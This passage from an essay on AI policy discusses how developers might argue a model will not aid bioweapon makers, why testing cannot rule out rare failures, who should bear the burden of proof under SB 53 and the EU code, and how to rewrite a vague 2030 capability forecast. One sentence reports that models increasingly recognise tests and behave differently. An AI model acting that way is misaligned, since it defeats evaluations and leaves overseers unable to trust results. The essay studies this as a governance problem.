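Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model will not help beginners make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model gives beginners too little practical help, and support this with a laboratory trial like the one in the summer of 2025. Or it could accept that the model would help them without safeguards but argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, and support this with tests in which experts tried to get past them. Setting out the argument shows what each piece of evidence can support. The 2025 trial,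 for example, could not support a claim about a much more capable model.

Testing alone can rarely show that a failure is extremely unlikely. It would take about three million independent trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a nuclear weapon meets the Pentagon's one-in-a-million standard. Weapons engineers can also rely on features whose physics they understand, such as weak links, but AI developers understand much less about how their models work. More tests will not solve the problem if a model recognises them and behaves differently, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common.

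Critics who must prove that a model is dangerous will usually fail, because the developer has most of the information. The developer also profits from the release while other people bear much of the risk. These are good reasons to make developers prove that their models are safe. But nobody can prove that a model has no hidden fault, and a regulator who demanded such proof would be reasoning as Team B did about Soviet submarine detection. A fair rule would require the developer to argue that the model is safe and the regulator to state in advance what evidence would be enough.

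The current rules put only part of this burden on developers. Under SB 53, they must explain and report their safety work, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is stricter, since a company must judge the risk acceptable before it proceeds. It also calls for methods at least as good as the state of the art unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. But the company still writes the scenarios, sets the criteria and makes the first judgement about whether its model meets them.

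### Rewriting a sentence about 2030

Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030. They write in their summary that "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. This is honest about the uncertainty, but it covers almost every outcome and gives no odds, so no future could prove it wrong. "Plausible" and "could" also express the same doubt twice, a habit Kent tried to stop.

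A version that follows Directive 203 might read:

> AI capabilities, measured by METR's time horizons, will likely improve at least as fast from 2026 to 2030 as they did in 2025. Confidence in this judgement is low because it extends a trend that is only a few years old. It assumes that developers can keep adding chips and electricity, and progress will very likely slow if they can't. If AI takes over most AI research, progress may become several times faster. Time horizons that less than double in a year would count against the judgement, and growth of more than fiftyfold in a year would point to a sharp acceleration.

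The word "likely" is only an illustration, and a real analyst would have to defend it. The two warning signs lie on either side of the pace that AI 2027 estimated in early 2025. A doubling every four and a half months makes time horizons about six times longer in a year. The new version is harder to quote and no more likely to be right than its evidence allows. But a reader who disagrees can now say whether the problem is the trend, the supply of chips or the choice of measure, and anyone can check the forecast as results come in.
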